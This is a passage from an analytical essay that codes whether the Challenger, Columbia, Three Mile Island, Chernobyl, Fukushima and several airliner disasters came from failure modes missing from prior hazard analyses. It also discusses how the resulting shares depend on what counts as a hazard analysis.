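At the component level, the failure mode was clearly on the list. The entry also passes the control-based rule, because it describes a joint that opens under pressure and unseats its backup seal, which points to the control Ray had asked for in 1977, a joint that doesn't open. Choosing between "underrated" and "accepted" is harder. The rationale for retention supports "underrated", because it argued that the first ring would hold. But the joint had the list's worst rating, NASA granted a waiver from its own rule, and by August 1985 its managers had heard that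 the missing backup was critical. "Accepted" is therefore the better code, though only narrowly, because the same August briefing described flying as safe. The accident would count toward the broad share only if it were coded "underrated".

If the analysis has to contain the full path to the accident, Challenger's code changes to "unlisted", because the entry in the Critical Items List did not mention gas burning through the External Tank. This would not apply if some other NASA analysis had traced the flame to the tank. The change would add Challenger, which is otherwise left out of every share, to the standard share.

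Requiring the full path seems too strict here, because the part missing from the list would have added little to what the list already implied. An engineer who had foreseen the flame reaching the tank might have considered shielding the tank, but would still have wanted a better joint first, and the crew had no way to escape while the boosters were burning.

Cold is different because listing it as a hazard would have suggested a much easier control, waiting for a warmer day. When NASA and Thiokol analysed the backup ring in 1982 and 1983, they considered the joint's geometry but ignored the effect of temperature on the rubber. A coder who defines the failure mode as "cold stops the rings from sealing" would classify it as unlisted on the Critical Items List, but as underrated if Thiokol's flight reviews count as hazard analysis, since Thiokol noted the cold in those reviews and judged the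 condition acceptable.

### Foam and the leading edge

Columbia was also damaged during launch, but it was not destroyed until 16 days later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that a piece of insulating foam came off the External Tank 81.7 seconds into the flight, from a ramp near one of the struts that held the orbiter. The foam hit the front edge of the left wing, which was made of heat-resistant carbon panels, and breached it at or near panel 8. The breach had no effect in orbit, but during re-entry it let superheated air into the wing. The air melted the aluminium structure until the wing failed, 16 minutes before the planned landing.

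According to NASA's table of the Board's findings, foam came off the tank on almost all flights, and NASA did not fully understand why. The hazard also changed while the shuttle was in service. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a federal directive, debris strikes on the orbiter increased unexpectedly. This resembles the untested change of catalyst at Moerdijk, although the increase does not show that the new process caused the strike on Columbia.

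Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, who worked on risk analysis at and for NASA, describe the change in debris strikes in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They write that people knew before the accident that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter, and that NASA had models to predict how much foam would damage the leading edge but had not validated them over the full range of flight conditions. After the accident, investigators fired foam at test articles, and the Board's findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, describe a wide range of impact damage. The whole investigation took less than seven months, so NASA could probably have run such tests years earlier.

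The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA hadn't done so partly for cultural reasons. It listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the practices that harmed safety. Diane Vaughan had described the same habit in her study of Challenger. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she argues that production pressure and a culture of hierarchy and rule-following led to the normalization of deviance, first with O-ring damage and later with foam strikes. The parallel is persuasive, but Vaughan wrote most of the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter isn't independent support for her theory.

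An entry reading "foam comes off the tank and hits the orbiter" passes the control-based rule because it points to a fix the Board recommended, keeping the foam on the tank. Benjamin and colleagues' account of the poorly tested models suggests that NASA had considered the hazard and misjudged it, so "underrated" is the best code for the component failure. It is probably the best code for the full path too, because a model of damage to the leading edge shows that somebody had considered foam striking it. The code would change to "unlisted" if the formal hazard reports mentioned foam damage only in general terms and the models played no part in the hazard analysis.

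Knowing the full failure path was more useful for Columbia than for Challenger. Anyone who believed that foam could break a panel had a reason to inspect the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and people at NASA did request imagery during the flight. By the time Mission Control saw signs of trouble during re-entry, it was too late to save the shuttle.

| Accident | How the coder describes the failure mode | Best code | Shares it counts towards |
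|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The joint opens and its seals leak | Accepted, narrowly over underrated | None |
| Challenger | Cold stops the rings from sealing | Underrated if flight reviews count, otherwise unlisted | Broad, or standard and broad |
| Challenger | A leaking joint burns through the External Tank | Unlisted | Standard and broad |
| Columbia | Foam comes off the tank | Underrated | Broad |
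| Columbia | Foam breaches the leading edge | Underrated, or unlisted if no hazard report covered it | Broad, or standard and broad |

### Underappreciated risks and untraced interactions

Benjamin and colleagues classify both accidents as underappreciated risks rather than unknown ones. They argue that NASA had removed most of the unknowns before the first flight, because the launch technology was fairly mature and it had tested the new parts extensively. In their view, poor validation and overconfidence after earlier successes led people to underestimate the dangers, and the memos and flight records support this.

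But Benjamin and colleagues use "underappreciated" more broadly than the code "underrated". If somebody knew that O-rings fail in the cold but no document described the gas's path from the joint to the tank, they would still call the risk underappreciated, whereas a coder who required the full path would call it unlisted. Like critics of hazard analysis, they also stress that such risks often involve interactions that designers never intended and that tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal. Their classification is therefore good evidence against the code "unknown" but little evidence of whether the analyses contained the complete paths.

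Investigators had to map such interactions after Columbia broke up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes one fault tree with 234 elements for the orbiter alone, and another with 295 faults that each involved more than one part of the shuttle. That is far fewer than the millions of combinations in Perrow's argument, and an analyst who spent a full working day on each of the 295 would finish in a little over a year. This estimate understates the work of analyzing hazards in advance, because the investigators were explaining a single accident and already knew how it had ended.

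Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, and the documents support him. One component failed, the damage spread in a way that engineers could follow, and the organisation had test results showing that the component was faulty. The Rogers Commission's view, in the words of *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, was that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". Turner's theory fits the documents even better, because the people who understood the joint and the people who approved the launch were mostly different people. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint's seal "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about."

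Some of this clarity comes from hindsight, since the Commission knew the joint had failed when it searched the files, and it did no similar search for parts that worked. Hindsight affects the joint's Criticality 1 rating less, because NASA assigned it three years before the accident and anyone can check it.

### Two accidents in 135 flights

NASA lost two orbiters in 135 shuttle flights, which is far too few accidents to estimate how often disasters come from unknown failure modes. Neither accident came from one, so the strict share is 0 out of 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 84%. Even if half of all shuttle disasters came from unknown failure modes, there would be a one in four chance that two accidents both came from known ones. The two accidents also provide less information than two unrelated accidents would, because they happened in the same organisation, with similar habits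 of reasoning from past success.

The share of these two disasters that came from failure modes missing from earlier hazard analyses depends on how much the analyses had to describe. It is 0 out of 2 if they only had to list the component failure. If they had to list the full path from that failure to the disaster, it is 1 out of 2, or 2 out of 2 if Columbia's hazard reports turn out not to cover the wing's leading edge.

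The 133 safe flights don't show that NASA's lists were nearly complete, either. If the lists had omitted failure modes that together had a 1 in 200 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the programme would still have had about an even chance (0.995¹³⁵, or 51%) of completing all 135 flights without an accident from any of them.

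## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The written record on nuclear power is longer than the shuttle's, and more disputed. In the same paper, Benjamin and colleagues counted three core-melt accidents at commercial nuclear plants up to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). In their view, only Fukushima came from a known risk. But engineers had described an important part of each accident before it happened, so whether an accident is classified as a known risk depends on which documents count as the hazard analysis.

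### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with failures outside the nuclear part of the plant. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then stuck open and let coolant escape, according to Wikipedia's *Three Mile Island accident*. Operators judged the amount of water in the system by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure. The stuck valve was on top of this tank. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The gauge therefore showed a high level while the reactor was losing water. The operators cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted.

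Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977 and that the level in the pressuriser had risen. Operators there also stopped the emergency pumps, but the core survived.

In a memo of 1 November 1977, Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested that the company should perhaps tell its customers. The blogger Devanney writes that the department responsible for operator training dismissed his suggestion. One of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing because everything had turned out fine. This reasoning is a clear case of outcome bias. In February 1978, 13 months before Three Mile Island's core melted, Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency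 core cooling at the company, sent a much stronger memo.

Because of these memos, a stuck valve combined with a misleading water level cannot be coded as "unknown". The President's Commission concluded that both the manufacturer and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. Some of the plant's procedures were also inadequate, including those for the pressuriser and for a loss of coolant.

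The Reactor Safety Study came out in 1975, so it could have covered the same combination. It estimated the probability that emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that this estimate left out inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, which they consider the main reason the core melted.

The best code for this accident is "unlisted", and an entry for a relief valve that sticks open would not have changed that. Such an entry would have pointed to a second valve that could close off the leak and to pumps that could replace the lost water. The plant had both, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and didn't use them properly. Under the rule for failed safeguards, the code depends on what defeated them, which was the misleading water level. The study assessed American reactors in general, so an entry for the misleading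 water level in the plant's own safety analysis could change the code, but the state of the plant's procedures makes such an entry unlikely.

The Davis-Besse event also bears on Perrow's claim that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. The stuck valve and the rising water level occurred together at two plants within 18 months, which would be unlikely if the combination were due to chance. Perrow could reply that the other faults in his explanation had not occurred with them before, and a coder who described the accident in that much detail could still classify it as unknown. However, an instruction to keep the pumps running would probably have saved the core, even if nobody had foreseen those other faults.

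### Chernobyl

Chernobyl's reactors used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. If more of the water turned to steam, the power could rise and produce still more steam.

On the night of 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The reactor's power had dropped to 30 megawatts of heat, and they could raise it only to 200, although the test called for 700. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons. As the turbine slowed, the pumps slowed too, and more of the water turned to steam. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the button that drives all the rods into the core. In Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, alarms for a runaway rise in power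 came on three seconds later.

The rods themselves may have caused much of that rise. Most of them had a length of graphite hanging underneath, which kept water out of the rod's channel while the rod was up. When a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

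The danger depended on the reactivity margin, a measure of how much absorption the rods already in the core were providing. The rules required a margin equivalent to at least 15 rods. Research after the accident showed that with a margin of seven rods, the emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for its first eight seconds. Nobody knows for certain what started the power surge, and some analysts think the extra steam was enough. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor".

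Engineers had measured the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. According to one letter about the Ignalina tests, translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, lowering 24 emergency rods increased reactivity by 0.03β. A reactor's power can surge uncontrollably almost instantly if it gains a whole β, so the measured effect was small. But it could be much larger when the power was unevenly distributed through the core. The institute in charge of the reactor's science called the effect extremely dangerous and thought that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

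The chief designer may have known about the effect even earlier. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 findings the IAEA reprinted, mentions his February 1977 proposal to offset it by inserting short rods from below during an emergency shutdown. Nobody carried this out at Unit 4. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, a page on the Chornobyl plant's website, engineers had planned upgrades to these reactors but made them slowly or not at all.

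After the 1983 tests, the chief designer told all the plants with reactors of this type about the effect and said he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, and the IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten." Chernobyl's operators had the rule about a margin of 15 rods, but they thought it was meant to keep the power even across the core. They also could not easily check the margin, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

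Even the proposed limit on withdrawing control rods might not have prevented the accident. It would have let operators withdraw 150 of the 211 rods completely, as long as the others were at least half a metre into the core. The Soviet commission calculated that operators could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods. Before the accident, engineers had also proposed redesigning the rods to remove the water below the graphite, which would have been a better control.

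The plant's formal hazard analysis was its Technical Safety Report, which the authorities approved in 1975. The Soviet commission found that the report listed none of the ways the design broke the safety rules, and so included no measures to compensate for them. The designers had calculated that if a large pipe broke, the loss of water would eventually shut the reactor down by itself. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that losing the water would instead add about 5β of reactivity. Another 1980 study described how a smaller margin made the effect of steam worse, and analysts used it in the safety analysis for a later stage of the plant than the one Unit 4 belonged to.

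Chernobyl is "unlisted" if only the safety report counts. It is "underrated" if the letters and test results count too, because the IAEA's advisers describe a widespread belief that the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never arise. "Unlisted" seems better, because nobody put the measured effect into the plant's safety analysis, where people planning a test could have found it.

Benjamin and colleagues give a different reason for placing Chernobyl outside the existing analyses. They attribute it to errors of commission, actions that people should not have taken, and say that risk analyses at the time did not cover such errors. Soviet experts gave a similar account in Vienna in August 1986, when they blamed the operators for an improbable series of violations and did not mention the problem with the rods. The IAEA's advisers accepted that account at first. By 1992 they had learned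 that some of the supposed violations, including running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule, though they still thought the operators had made serious mistakes.

A coder would mark the failure "unlisted" under either description, but one who used only the 1986 account would search the files for operators who break rules and might never find the letters about the rods.

### Fukushima

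The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck at 2:46 p.m. and cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, and diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators, pumps, wiring and battery supply that most of the plant relied on. Without power, the operators struggled to cool or even monitor the reactors. Core damage began in Unit 1 that evening, in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012).

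The location of the equipment made the flood damage much worse. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea and the seawater pumps only 4 metres above it, while the water rose to about 14 metres. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had lowered the site before building, which the American Nuclear Society says made it easier to bring in equipment from the port. The emergency generators and the equipment distributing their power were in or near the plant, where the water could reach them. One air-cooled generator kept working and supplied Unit 6. Units 5 and 6 both shut down safely.

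TEPCO designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2007 a team at the company estimated a 10% chance of a tsunami at least that high within 50 years, according to Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima*. In 2008 a trial calculation by TEPCO, based on an opinion that a government earthquake body had published in 2002, gave a height usually quoted as 15.7 metres, well above the level of the main buildings. TEPCO describes the calculation as part of an internal study of how to handle that opinion.

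The consequences of such a wave were also known. Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites a report by Japan's official nuclear safety organisation about reactors of roughly the same size and type. It predicted that a 15-metre tsunami hitting a 13-metre breakwater would knock out every source of power. The National Diet of Japan's commission, which had legal powers to demand documents, found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total blackout. They also knew that a tsunami larger than they had assumed could disable the seawater pumps and damage the cores. The people responsible for the plant therefore knew about the failure mode and had discussed it.

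Choosing between "underrated" and "accepted" is harder. In favour of "underrated", the commission found that TEPCO had used a biased calculation to defend its belief that the tsunami risk was low. The regulator had told operators that they need not consider a total blackout because it was improbable and other protections existed, and then asked the operators to write the justification. In favour of "accepted", the commission concluded that TEPCO and the regulators had either deliberately postponed safety measures or put their own organisations' interests first. According to a later review by the International House of Japan (2026), the criminal investigation and trials revealed that TEPCO's management had put off preparing for a tsunami.

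The Diet commission's account contains no TEPCO document comparable to the waiver for Challenger's joint, in which NASA accepted a danger already rated as serious. "Underrated" is therefore a slightly better code for Fukushima than "accepted". The code would change to "accepted" if evidence showed that the managers who postponed the work believed the 15.7-metre estimate.

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk, but reply that a single accident of its kind could have been an extremely rare event that happened by chance. They are right to warn against judging a probability by one outcome, but TEPCO's own estimates from 2007 and 2008 are also evidence.

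The Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called Fukushima "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen and prevented. He was assigning blame with hindsight, and his judgement is consistent with classing the failure mode as either "underrated" or "accepted".

Requiring the full path to the accident would give a third code. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to the agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that people had assumed no plant would lose all electrical power for more than a short time, and had not considered a crisis at several reactors at once. On that description, the accident was unlisted. But the control-based rule doesn't require the full path, because "a tsunami floods the site and cuts off all power" already points to a higher sea wall or to generators further uphill, either of which could have protected all the reactors.

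The tsunami may not have been the only cause. The commission thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, though nobody could inspect the equipment to check. It suspected that TEPCO had blamed the tsunami to avoid responsibility, because a tsunami was easier to present as unexpected. TEPCO knew from its interim assessments that the plant needed many reinforcements against earthquakes. It had moved the deadline for completing the checks from June 2009 to January 2016, and had not reinforced Units 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck. If the leak turned out to be decisive, the natural code for the accident would be "accepted".

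### Counting accidents and counting cores

The shares also depend on whether Fukushima is counted as one accident or as several damaged reactors. Benjamin and colleagues count it as one event because it had a single initiating cause. In a footnote, they add that fuel melted in two reactors and one spent fuel pool, where used fuel cools under water.

That footnote conflicts with the official account. The National Diet of Japan's commission records when core damage began in three reactors, but says only that damage to the spent fuel at Unit 4 "could have occurred". Unit 4 exploded even though it was closed for inspection, and the commission's timeline shows hydrogen flowing into it from Unit 3. The explosion may have led people to think that the fuel in Unit 4's pool had melted.

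The mistake does not affect the NASA authors' count of three accidents, but anyone who used the footnote to count melted reactor cores would get four instead of the correct five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

The next table gives each share by accident, with the share by core in brackets.

| Basis for the codes | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Strict | Standard | Broad |
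|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal hazard analyses and the control-based rule | Unlisted | Unlisted | Underrated | 0% (0%) | 67% (40%) | 100% (100%) |
| The same, but TEPCO knew the danger was serious | Unlisted | Unlisted | Accepted | 0% (0%) | 67% (40%) | 67% (40%) |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Unlisted | Unlisted | Known risk | 0% (0%) | 67% (40%) | 67% (40%) |
| Engineers' memos and letters also count | Underrated | Underrated | Underrated | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (100%) |
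| The analysis must contain the full path | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unlisted | 0% (0%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Three Mile Island as an unforeseen combination | Unknown | Unlisted | Underrated | 33% (20%) | 67% (40%) | 100% (100%) |

Benjamin and colleagues did not use these codes, so their row is a translation of their findings into them. They say the existing analyses did not include the causes of the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents. Both cases are coded "unlisted" rather than "unknown" because there had been earlier warnings at Davis-Besse and Ignalina. None of the three shares includes accidents from known risks that had been rated correctly.

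Their row has the same percentages as the one in which TEPCO knew the danger was serious, because in both rows the analysis neither missed nor underestimated the danger at Fukushima. The percentages therefore don't separate the possible bad luck in their row from the negligence in the other.

The standard share depends more on which documents count as hazard analysis than on whether accidents or cores are counted. If memos and letters count, the share falls from 67% to zero. That would be a generous definition, because the memos about Davis-Besse stayed inside Babcock & Wilcox and could not help an operator at Three Mile Island. Counting by core instead of by accident lowers the standard share from 67% to 40% in four of the six rows and makes no difference in the other two. Fukushima is one of the three accidents but accounts for three of the five cores, so counting by core gives its code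 more weight.

Counting accidents is better than counting cores for estimating how often disasters come from missing failure modes, because a single tsunami and the same decisions about how to prepare for it led to the damage in all three Fukushima cores. Counting cores might be useful for measuring losses, though only crudely, because Chernobyl's one damaged core released far more radioactive material than Three Mile Island's.

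Counting cores instead of accidents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With two unlisted accidents out of three, the 95% interval for the standard share is 9% to 99%. With two unlisted cores out of five, it would be 5% to 85%, which is narrower only because the calculation treats Fukushima's three cores as independent.

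## Aviation accidents and certification safety assessments

The most direct attempt to count how many aviation disasters came from failure modes missing from earlier hazard analyses failed for lack of records, even though aviation looks like the best field for such a count. Airliner crashes are far more common than reactor meltdowns, investigators publish long reports on them, and manufacturers must show a regulator in writing that a new design is safe before it carries passengers.

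### How a manufacturer shows that an airliner is safe

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each airliner design. The manufacturer assesses the hazards and the FAA reviews the results, according to the *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. Certifying the Boeing 777 took four years and 6,500 Boeing employees. The FAA had about 250 technical staff, plus company engineers, according to slides for the NTSB's *Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes*.

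Analysts begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft has to do, such as hold its pitch, and ask what would happen if it failed to do so or did so wrongly. They rate each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, not by which part broke. A snapped linkage that jams the elevator (the surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose) is critical only if the jam leaves the aircraft in an attitude that threatens safe flight. FAA policy has five severity classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Analysts then build fault trees, which work down from the serious conditions to their causes, and an FMEA, which works up from the parts to their effects, and check that the two agree.

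A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing has to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one per billion flight hours at most. For failures that only make the aircraft or crew less able to cope, the limit is about one per 100,000 hours. Test programmes are too short to confirm a one-in-a-billion rate (the 777's covered just over 7,000 hours), so manufacturers have to calculate it from component data.

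The calculation is sensitive to small assumptions, such as how long a fault can stay hidden, which engineers call its exposure time. Suppose a control and its backup each fail once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure). If the crew notices a dead backup within an hour, they lose the control only when both fail in the same hour, about once in 10 billion hours, which easily meets the target. But if the backup can fail without the crew noticing and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, there is about a 0.5% chance on a typical flight that it has already failed. The crew then loses the control once in 20 million hours, which is fifty times the permitted rate.

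The target also applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure about once in 10 million hours.

Severity ratings affect both the target and how closely analysts examine a system. If analysts wrongly rate a condition as mild at the start, they may never look for the component failures that could cause it, and the analysis may omit those failures.

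In 2006 the safety assessments also excluded two large areas, the strength of structures such as wings and mistakes by the crew. Engineers test structures against fixed criteria, such as the requirement to bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. No regulation explicitly addressed crew mistakes. An accident in either area counts as unlisted unless another part of the certification work covered it.

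### Why accident statistics do not give the share

Accident statistics usually sort crashes by what happened, such as loss of control, flight into terrain or component failure, so they can't show whether an earlier hazard analysis had considered the failure. The NTSB attributed both USAir Flight 427 and Alaska Airlines Flight 261 to a loss of control that followed a mechanical failure. The manufacturer had considered and dismissed the failure behind Flight 427, but the certification documents never mentioned the one behind Flight 261.

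For the 2006 study, NTSB staff searched worldwide accident records from 1962 to 2001 for crashes that might raise questions about certification. They found 55 and sorted them by what had failed:

| What failed | Entries |
|---|---|
| Airframe structure | 14 |
| Flight and ground controls | 10 |
| Engine or propeller | 9 |
| Protection against ice | 8 |
| Containment of engine fragments | 6 |
| Fuel tanks | 6 |
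| Fire detection or suppression | 2 |

The agency considered a statistical review but abandoned it because many of the investigators had not collected information about certification. Even with access to its own files, it could not say how many of its 55 cases came from something missing from the hazard analysis.

Even with complete records, the 55 entries would have been a poor denominator. Alaska 261 appears twice, one entry covers "various" faults in a single type of aircraft, another is a rudder jam that a captain noticed before leaving the ground, and one of the fuel tank explosions began with a bomb.

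The FAA has a library of lessons from past accidents, grouped by theme. One theme, in the FAA's *Transport Airplane*, concerns assumptions about how a part or a person would behave. It is useful for finding cases, but counting its accidents would not give the share caused by missing failure modes either, because the library's editors chose accidents for their lessons. A false assumption can also be coded either way, since analysts may have written it down and misjudged it or never noticed they were making it.

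The NTSB settled for studying four accidents that had enough documentation. Excluding the attacks of 11 September, these made up 17% of US airlines' fatal accidents from 1994 to 2001 (4 of 24) but 61% of the deaths (715 of 1,166). Estimates of how much of the danger in flying comes from failures of aircraft systems therefore depend heavily on whether they count accidents or deaths.

### Failures that engineers had considered

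On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, went out of control near Pittsburgh and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB concluded that the rudder had swung to its limit, most likely opposite to the pilot's command. The valve that directed hydraulic fluid to the rudder had two slides, one inside the other, so that one could still work if the other jammed. The outer slide had probably jammed and the inner one had moved too far.

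FAA staff had asked about the 737's rudder design in 1965. The 737 was the only twin-engine airliner with wing-mounted engines that relied on a single rudder panel and actuator. Boeing answered that if one slide jammed, the other would connect the right flow paths, and that the ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft) could overcome the rudder at any angle. The FAA accepted this. Thirty years later, tests showed that with the flaps slightly extended, the ailerons couldn't overcome a full rudder deflection below 187 knots. Other tests in 1996 showed that one jammed slide could make the rudder reverse.

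The best code for the Boeing 737 rudder case is "underrated". "The rudder goes hard over" is specific enough to count as a listed hazard because it suggests two remedies, more roll control or a second actuator, and either would help regardless of why the rudder moved. Boeing had considered a hardover but wrongly judged that the ailerons could counter it. There is a respectable case for "unlisted", because the valve's second slide was a safeguard and a reversal defeated it. But engineers had changed the prototype in 1966 to prevent "reverse flow" in the valve, which could suggest that they had considered reversal, although the valve's maker later said the phrase meant only internal leakage.

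The investigation also shows that a failure mode can take years to identify. Another 737, United Flight 585, had crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people. The NTSB could not explain the crash in its 1992 report and attributed it to the same valve only in 2001. A researcher who coded the crash in 1995 would have had no failure mode to look for in the earlier hazard analyses. After the Flight 427 report, a team from government and industry re-examined the 737's rudder system and found several other failure conditions that the original certification had not considered.

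TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996 when fuel vapour in its centre wing tank ignited, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB could not establish with certainty what ignited the vapour, but thought a short circuit outside the tank had most likely sent excessive voltage into it through the fuel gauge wiring.

Fuel tank explosions were already a known hazard. Lightning had ignited a tank on an Iranian Air Force 747 in 1976, and the centre tank of a Philippine 737 had exploded on the ground in 1990. Designers assumed that the vapour was always flammable and tried to keep every source of ignition out of the tank. The 747's original certification did not require a fault tree for a fuel tank explosion. When Boeing prepared one for the investigators, the NTSB and NASA thought some of its failure rates and exposure times were too low.

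The NTSB rejected the whole approach because "all possible ignition sources cannot be predicted and reliably eliminated." It wanted a defence that would work whatever the spark, such as a gas in the tank that stops the vapour from burning. The FAA at first considered this too expensive, and in 1998 an advisory committee put the cost at more than $20 billion, but the FAA had a working prototype by 2002.

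Under the control-based rule, Flight 800 is coded "underrated". A vapour explosion in the tank was an established hazard and points to that remedy, but designers believed that excluding ignition was enough. A coder who asks how the spark reached the tank might choose "unlisted" instead, but that code would depend on the NTSB's best guess about the source.

### Failures outside the assessment

Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed off California on 31 January 2000 and killed 88 people. The horizontal part of an MD-83's tail tilts when a long screw turns inside a nut. On Flight 261, the threads inside the nut had worn away completely. The manufacturer's certification documents covered a broken screw, a broken tube inside the screw, and the loss of 90% of the nut's threads, but not the loss of all of them.

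The safety analysis did not include wear of the screw and nut as a failure mode, for two reasons. The screw and nut counted as structure, so nobody had to analyse them as part of a control system, and nobody could work out a failure rate for a part that wears. An analysis that requires a failure rate for every entry tends to omit failure modes whose rates can't be calculated.

People knew about the wear. In 1964 the manufacturer recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours, and after several worn assemblies turned up in 1966, it introduced a check for looseness. Both controls weakened over the years. Alaska Airlines greased the screw every 500 hours in 1987 but only about every 2,500 hours by 1996, and the interval between its looseness checks grew from 5,000 hours to about 9,550. The manufacturer also lengthened its recommended greasing interval, to 3,600 hours. Boeing,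 which had by then taken over the company, told the NTSB's hearing that these decisions were made without considering the original greasing recommendation and that its design engineers had not known about them.

"Unlisted" is a better code here than "underrated", although the wear was on record with controls against it. Maintenance was the safeguard, and it failed because its intervals were repeatedly extended without anyone analysing the effect on this part. An entry for the loss of all the threads would also have pointed to the need for a device that held the tail in place without them, which the NTSB later recommended if practicable.

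The same distinction between structure and system had mattered in 1991, when an Atlantic Southeast Airlines Embraer 120 crashed at Brunswick, Georgia, after a propeller control malfunctioned, killing 23 people. Two parts of the control had been certified as engine structure, so the manufacturer did not have to analyse how the propeller would respond if they failed. This accident is "unlisted" too, unless someone did the analysis voluntarily.

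American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York on 12 November 2001, killing 265 people, including five on the ground. After the Airbus A300 flew into another aircraft's wake, the first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth, and the resulting load tore off the fin. Airbus had changed how the rudder was limited at high speed, partly because the new mechanism had less severe failure modes. But the change also made the pedals more sensitive. They could move four inches at 135 knots, but only 1.2 inches at 250 knots. The comparison of the two mechanisms seems to have covered mechanical failures thoroughly, but paid much less attention to how a startled pilot might use a working rudder.

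Regulations did not require manufacturers to consider alternating pedal movements, and Airbus said that pilots never needed to make them. But in August 1997 Boeing, Airbus and the FAA had sent American Airlines a joint letter about its training, which encouraged pilots to use the rudder in upsets. They warned that reversing the rudder could load the fin beyond its design strength. The failure mode therefore cannot be coded "unknown", and if only the certification analysis counts, the code is "unlisted". A coder who also counts the letter would probably choose "accepted", because Boeing, Airbus and the FAA understood how serious the danger was and the NTSB found that no action followed.

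The NTSB recommended in 2006 that safety assessments cover structural failures and human interaction with aircraft systems. Human interaction became a concern again after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS had pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have. Broderick reports in *NTSB Urges Reassessment Of Pilot Performance Assumptions* that the NTSB concluded that basic design assumptions about how pilots respond to failures and warnings were inadequate.

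Pilots count as a safeguard when an assessment relies on them to correct a fault, so the code for the MAX depends on whether its assessment considered that pilots might respond late or wrongly. The crashes are "underrated" if it considered this and judged the danger small, and "unlisted" if it assumed pilots would respond correctly. Estimates made after an aircraft enters service can have similar problems. The Columbian describes an independent report that criticized the FAA's method for assessing risk, which the agency had used on the MAX. The method gives very precise probabilities, although some of them come from subjective judgement instead of data.

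### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The engine hangs from a pylon, and a steel bearing helps hold the back of the pylon to the wing. Ryan reports in *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation* that fatigue cracks had started at a groove in the ring around this bearing and covered about 75% of the broken surface.

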